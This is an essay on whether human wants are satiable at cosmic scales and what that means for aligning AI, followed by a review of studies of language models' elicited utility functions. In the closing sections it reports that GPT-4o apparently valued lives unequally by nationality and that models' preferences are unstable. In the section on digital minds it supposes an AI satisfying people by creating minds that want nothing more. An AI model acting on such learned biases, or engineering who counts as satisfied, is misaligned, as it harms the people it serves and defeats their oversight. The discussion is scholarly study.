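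The main reply to the argument is that we can't tell whether people have a linear want at all, or whether it would stay linear. On a scale where satisfying all of a person's ordinary wants is worth 1, a concern worth 10⁻⁹ for the first star system might level off once it had added 0.1. Nobody could distinguish this capped concern from an unlimited one by studying people on Earth, but for someone who had it, satisfying their ordinary wants alone would provide 91 per cent of the maximum possible value.

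Gambles over the future are much more informative here than everyday behaviour. Someone with the unlimited concern should give up a certain common-sense utopia for a 1 in 10¹³ chance of filling 10²² star systems, with extinction otherwise. If they would refuse even a 10 per cent chance, and the refusal reflects how much they value each outcome, then any linear concern they have must value each star system at less than 10⁻²¹ of the utopia's value. Such a refusal would be strong evidence against all but the weakest unlimited want, if people's answers to such questions can be trusted.

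### New things to want

People who name an ideal income or turn down extra work are thinking of what money can buy today. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would probably have found that more horses make people better off only up to a limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with only horses, however many they had.

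A person with a million horses might enjoy being a great khan, so Trammell imagines a society where everyone has a million horses and nobody outranks the rest. Antibiotics and recorded music still seem better than the horses.

In Trammell's model, people spread their spending evenly over *L* kinds of goods and value each extra unit of a kind less the more of it they have. If η is 2 and each kind starts to add value at one unit, total consumption *C* is worth L(1 − L/C). The population argument has the same pattern, with people in place of kinds of goods. Spreading 1,000 units over 100 kinds gives a value of 90. Doubling the units to 2,000 raises it only to 95, but doubling the number of kinds as well raises it to 180. So one person's welfare could grow in proportion to resources, even though they soon have enough of each thing, as long as new kinds of things keep appearing.

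Only goods that do something new have this effect. Trammell points out that a loaf of bread twice the usual size gives people nothing they couldn't get by buying two loaves.

The welfare gains from new goods so far are hard to measure. *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy* estimates that American welfare grew by between 1.5 and 10 per cent a year from 1800 to 2000, depending on the measure. Compounded over two centuries, those rates give a rise of between 20-fold and nearly 200 million-fold.

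Saving could provide further evidence, because people have more reason to save for a richer future if they expect new things to buy, as Scanlon (2019) also finds in *New goods and asset prices*. In Trammell's model, if consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and the range of goods by 1 per cent, an economist who ignored the new goods would infer from people's saving that η is half its true value. Trammell notes that people seem to have a lower η when they save than when they take risks. But this evidence looks weak, because correcting for publication bias raises the estimates from saving and lowers those from risk.

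New goods could also delay the point at which rich people run out of uses for money and turn to moral goods. Trammell argues, in a paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), that standard models exaggerate how far growth will lead people to replace consumption with other goods.

One person can enjoy only so many kinds of things, however, because a day has 24 hours. Longer lives would relax that limit. If every extra year counts, as in Jones's model, a cap on how much someone can enjoy in one year does not cap the value of a life that medicine can keep extending.

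Altered minds could also raise the limit on how intense each moment can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay cites a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents said the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. It also quotes Bertrand Russell and Fyodor Dostoevsky on moments of joy for which they would have given up years of life, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt either would have done so. Both men had ordinary human brains, and minds built differently might be capable of far more intense experiences. Such reports are weak evidence of how much more intense, since nobody has a reliable unit for intensity.

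Even a much higher ceiling could be low by cosmic standards. If each of the 8 billion people alive today needed the entire output of a star to be fully satisfied, they would use less than one part in a trillion of the stars within reach. They would run short only if each wanted something on the scale of a galaxy, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, or two and a half per person.

### Do people already have these preferences?

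Ord calculates that the expansion of the universe puts about three galaxies a year permanently beyond our reach. For someone who values happy star systems linearly and expects humanity to otherwise settle those galaxies, each year of delay loses far more than all the wars in history have destroyed. Hardly anyone who hears this is upset. They may not care, or they may never have formed a preference about galaxies, in which case they would have to make one up to answer a survey.

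People often value even familiar things arbitrarily. In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with the highest numbers offered about three times as much as those with the lowest. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the better of two similar products, such as a keyboard and a trackball, so their answers looked orderly. This weakens the argument that people must have real views about population size because their answers to similar questions agree. A person could answer the first question arbitrarily and then answer the rest to match.

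Someone can still have a preference about a case they have never considered if it follows from a principle they already hold. Most people have never added 4,817 to 2,966, but they would accept the correct answer. If someone firmly believes that every happy life adds the same amount of good, wherever and whenever it is lived, that belief settles what they should think about 10²² star systems. Someone who only wants the people they know to do well has no use for distant galaxies.

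Many people hold principles that conflict at cosmic scales. They may think that each life matters equally and also that a solar system full of happy people would be enough. These beliefs don't conflict in decisions on Earth, so people have never had to choose between them.

There is no obvious way to combine such beliefs. Suppose someone is equally drawn to a linear view and to a capped view on which common-sense utopia has 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. If we set the value of the best future at 1 on both views and average them, common-sense utopia is worth 0.45, so the person should prefer it to a 10 per cent chance of the best future. If we instead set the value of common-sense utopia at 1 on both views, the best future is worth 10²² on the linear view and about 5 × 10²¹ on average, so the person should give up common-sense utopia for a 1 in 10²¹ chance of the best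 future.

The Forethought essay criticises the approach that treats the best future as equally valuable on both views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this approach, that discovery should have cut the weight of the linear view more than a billionfold in choices unrelated to distant galaxies, such as how many people should live on Earth. That seems absurd, but the other approach gives the linear view almost complete control over any choice about the distant future, even for someone who thinks that view is probably wrong. A person's everyday behaviour doesn't show which approach they would accept, and if they had to choose, they would be forming a new preference.

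## Would an AI aligned to actual preferences have a wide or a narrow target?

An AI acting on people's behalf might have to decide what to do with distant galaxies before most people had formed any preference about them. How many futures would count as success depends partly on how much of the available resources the AI would have to use well. It also depends on how particular people are about how it uses them, which we can't infer from whether their preferences are satiable.

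### Quantity and content

Imagine that an AI gives everyone $10 million, perfect health and as much free time as they want. It also feeds them factory-farmed meat, because that is what they buy. According to Forethought, factory farms already kill over 70 billion land animals a year, and in this future they kill far more. Someone who thinks cruelty to animals is a grave wrong has everything they wanted for themselves and still finds this future appalling. Extra resources wouldn't help, because the AI already has enough to close the farms. A devout person might feel the same about a rich world where nobody prays, and an environmentalist about one with no wild land left.

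So people whose wants all take few resources to meet could still have a narrow target. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the idea that moral value has an upper bound from the related idea that the best goods produce far more value per unit of resources than almost anything else. A low bound makes it easier to have enough resources, but if only a few uses of them are any good, most futures will still fall short.

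| What someone wants | Resources needed | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A long and comfortable life for themselves | Very little | Almost nothing that happens elsewhere |
| An end to cruelty to animals | Very little | Cruelty anywhere |
| A universe left wild | Nearly everything | Most settlement of other stars |
| As many happy lives as possible | Everything | Every less efficient use of matter |

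### The case for a wide target

Most of what people say they want for themselves belongs in the first row. If that is all they want, almost any future in which they are safe and free and have a small share of the available resources will satisfy them.

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) relies on human values being partly satiable in a plan for the case where nobody works out how to give an AI good values. The plan is to give the AI an extra goal that other AIs elsewhere in the universe could help achieve using few resources. The AI might then do some of what they want in return, and some of them might care about humans. Bostrom writes that "a little motivation would go a long way" if parts of human values are "highly resource-satiable".

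His formula for combining two goals shows why. Leaving out a negligible term, the AI's utility is

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

Here U₁ measures success at the AI's main goal, such as making paperclips, U₂ runs from 0 to 1, and γ is the weight on U₂. Bostrom uses U₂ for the extra goal, but it could equally measure how fully human wants are met. Suppose U₁ is proportional to the resources the AI keeps. If γ is 0.1, the AI would give up as much as 9 per cent of its resources to raise U₂ from 0 to 1. If that took only one of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, the AI would give up that galaxy even if γ were one in a billion.

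Satiable wants are also easy to accommodate in a bargain between people. In an example from a Forethought essay, most people want something like common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. The essay recommends giving easily satiable views a small fraction of all resources, since people with other views would give up so little.

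But Bostrom's phrase covers only "some parts of" human values, and an AI that slightly wants to please people must also have the right idea of what pleases them. If it cared only about their comfort, it might keep the factory farms.

### Wants that a share cannot satisfy

The people who asked for $100 billion do little to weaken this argument, because one solar system could probably provide even that. People who want to be ahead of everyone else are harder to satisfy, since giving one of them more makes the others worse off.

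People whose wants are linear in resources can't all get nearly everything they want. Forethought expects them to gain little from trading with each other, because each group's best use of a galaxy is probably almost worthless to the others. Some groups could still agree on a shared use. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom might agree to create beings who are very blissful and very wise. But two groups who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have no such compromise, even though their values look similar, and each would find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist than with the other.

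Commitments about the whole world can't be satisfied by giving their holders a region of their own. Bostrom calls a value porous if it applies to a large region but takes few resources to satisfy throughout it, which leaves room for other things. Opposition to cruelty is porous as long as few people want what it forbids. An animal advocate wouldn't be content with their own galaxy if cruelty continued in the next one, but every other galaxy could ban cruelty and still be used for almost anything else.

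Prohibitions like this rule out many futures without requiring a particular one. They make the target much narrower when people disagree about what to forbid. Someone who thinks nobody should ever create digital minds and someone who wants trillions of them can't both be satisfied in the same universe. Forethought warns that under majority rule, the majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly. The minority might then lose nearly everything it hoped for.

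People who strongly want to prevent suffering can also be threatened with it. In one of the essay's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. If suffering weighs much more heavily than happiness, a future in which people carried out even a few such threats could lose most of its value. Most people would want an AI to prevent this, whatever else they disagreed about.

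On present evidence, most people's wants for themselves would leave an aligned AI a wide target, but their moral commitments would rule out parts of it. How much they would rule out is much less certain, because people have rarely had to say which of their commitments apply to places they will never see.

### Choices, ideals and reflection

An AI that copied people's present choices would treat people as easy to please and not very generous. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which Forethought estimates is only 6 per cent of the income from their wealth. An AI that inferred their values from this would leave most of the universe to private projects or leave it unused.

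*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains why such inferences are risky. Many AI systems learn what people want by assuming that they usually choose what they prefer but sometimes make mistakes. In the most common model, the probability that someone chooses an option *c* is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of *c*)

where β measures how reliably they pick the better option. Choices between two options reveal only β multiplied by the difference in utility. Someone who takes the larger of two fortunes 60 per cent of the time may value it slightly more and choose fairly carefully, or value it ten times as much more and choose with a tenth of the care. So if people choose more carelessly between amounts they can't picture, an AI using this model will wrongly conclude that they have nearly enough.

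The paper adds that assuming more complicated kinds of error doesn't remove the difficulty. It cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out the absurd possibility that people are trying to get as little as possible of what they want. Some people also wouldn't accept a world without worship in exchange for any amount of wealth, so an AI that estimated a rate of exchange between their religion and prosperity from their shopping would have invented it.

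Judged by stated ideals, the target looks wide, because the typical ideal fortune and lifespan are tiny by cosmic standards. But surveys about a person's own ideal life leave out most of what that person wants for the rest of the world. Idealized preferences would include those wants, and after long reflection some people might want far more, or want to forbid more. An AI that aimed at idealized preferences could therefore have a narrower target than one that aimed at stated preferences.

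*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Different systems would then serve different purposes. This makes success much easier for any one system, because a good assistant doesn't have to produce the best possible future. But somebody would still have to decide what happens to the galaxies, and a person with linear preferences could lose almost everything they value even if every assistant were excellent.

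### One person, a majority or everyone

An AI that served a single user would have a wide target if that user wanted a quiet life, and a very narrow one if they wanted to fill the universe with monuments to themselves. The AI would also need to understand what the user wanted. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should want $10 to swap the first for the second. The models' answers broke rules like this often enough that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

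With more than one person, the result can depend on when they bargain. Suppose Maya and Tom divide the reachable universe using John Nash's bargaining rule, which maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. A comfortable life is worth 100 to Maya and takes a negligible share of the universe, while everything else together is worth only 1. Tom's preferences are linear in resources.

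If neither has anything yet and Maya takes an extra share *s*, the product is (100 + *s*) × (1 − *s*). This is highest when *s* is 0, so Maya gets her comfortable life and Tom gets the rest. But if Maya is already comfortable when they bargain, she has only *s* to gain, so the product is *s* × (1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* is a half. Getting half the universe raises Maya from 99 to 99.5 per cent of everything she could want, while Tom loses half of what he wants. Forethought makes the general point that people with quasilinear preferences take few resources to satisfy while they are poor, and many more once they are rich.

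If future people and digital minds count, there might be no amount of resources that is enough. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds could far outnumber humans and could also gain much more from each unit of resources. Even non-utilitarians might have to accept that such minds have a stronger claim to scarce resources than humans do.

Counting digital minds could also make the target too easy to hit. Forethought notes that people could design digital minds that never complained and enjoyed serving others. An AI that only had to satisfy whoever existed could fill the universe with minds that wanted nothing more than it gave them. Most people alive today would probably object, so it matters whether their preferences limit which minds the AI may create.

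### How language models value larger numbers

An AI might also have preferences of its own, left over from training. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure them by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They gave each outcome a score, with some random variation, chosen to predict the models' choices as well as possible. The scores fitted the choices of larger models better.

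Some outcomes differed only in quantity, such as the number of lives saved in a particular country. Mazeika and colleagues scored each quantity separately and then fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where *N* is the quantity, and *a* and *b* are constants for each good. The fit was often very close, though they left out of the analysis any good for which it was poor. They used the curves to calculate exchange rates, and found that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States.

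If a model really valued lives this way, it would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 1 or 10,000, although the gamble saves about 5,000 on average.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives similar scores for Qwen3.5 9B, a small model. Saving one cockroach scored −2.16, saving 2 humans scored 2.27, and saving 60 humans scored 2.91. Going from 2 humans to 60 therefore raised the score about a seventh as much as going from one cockroach to 2 humans.

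### Learned from people, or produced by the method?

The logarithm could be an artefact. Mazeika and colleagues point out that many utility functions produce the same ranking of outcomes. For example, a model that always prefers more lives could value them linearly or logarithmically. The shape of the curve depends mostly on how often the model's choices are inconsistent.

Suppose a model values every life equally but misjudges each number by a random percentage. It confuses 1,000 lives with 1,100 as often as 100 with 110. The method assigns the same score gap to pairs that the model confuses equally often, so it produces a logarithmic curve even though the model's values are linear.

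The wording could also flatten the curve, because the question asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. News that 1,000 people have been saved from a terminal illness implies that at least 1,000 people had one, which is worse than a single case.

One way to check is with gambles. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models scored a gamble closer to the average score of its possible outcomes, which random misjudgement of numbers wouldn't explain. This suggests that the scores measure more than consistency, but they tested gambles in general, not gambles over increasing numbers of lives. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures curvature more directly, by estimating models' attitudes to risk from their choices between investments, but it does so only for money.

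Models may also have learned the curve from people. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' scores resemble each other more than smaller models' do, and suggest that this is because their training text overlaps heavily. People write more about one rescued child than about ten thousand, so a model trained on their writing could easily pick up their scope insensitivity. But the resemblance isn't good evidence that models learned the curve this way, because a bias in the method would affect every model in the same way.

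Later work casts doubt on whether the models have stable curves. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task. The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed. But for the typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another, and the monetary value of a life nearly doubled. The no-task setting was one of the more unusual ones, so the original experiments may not have measured a neutral baseline.

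Some models don't reliably prefer better versions of an outcome to worse ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A model passed if it chose each better version at least as often as every worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41 per cent of the time, and 59 per cent when it could reason first. The test is strict, because one small reversal counts as a failure. It is also weak evidence about quantity, because Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that could be improved only by increasing a number.

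Asking models to rate how they feel about an outcome may not help much either. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) finds no robust evidence that such ratings explain models' choices better than the sums of money at stake.

How models rank outcomes probably comes largely from people, but the logarithmic shape is weak evidence about what either models or people value. Developers could still build that shape into an AI by accident. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73 to 91 per cent. Training a model the same way on people's quick answers about numbers of lives could teach it that the billionth life hardly counts, even if none of those people believed that.
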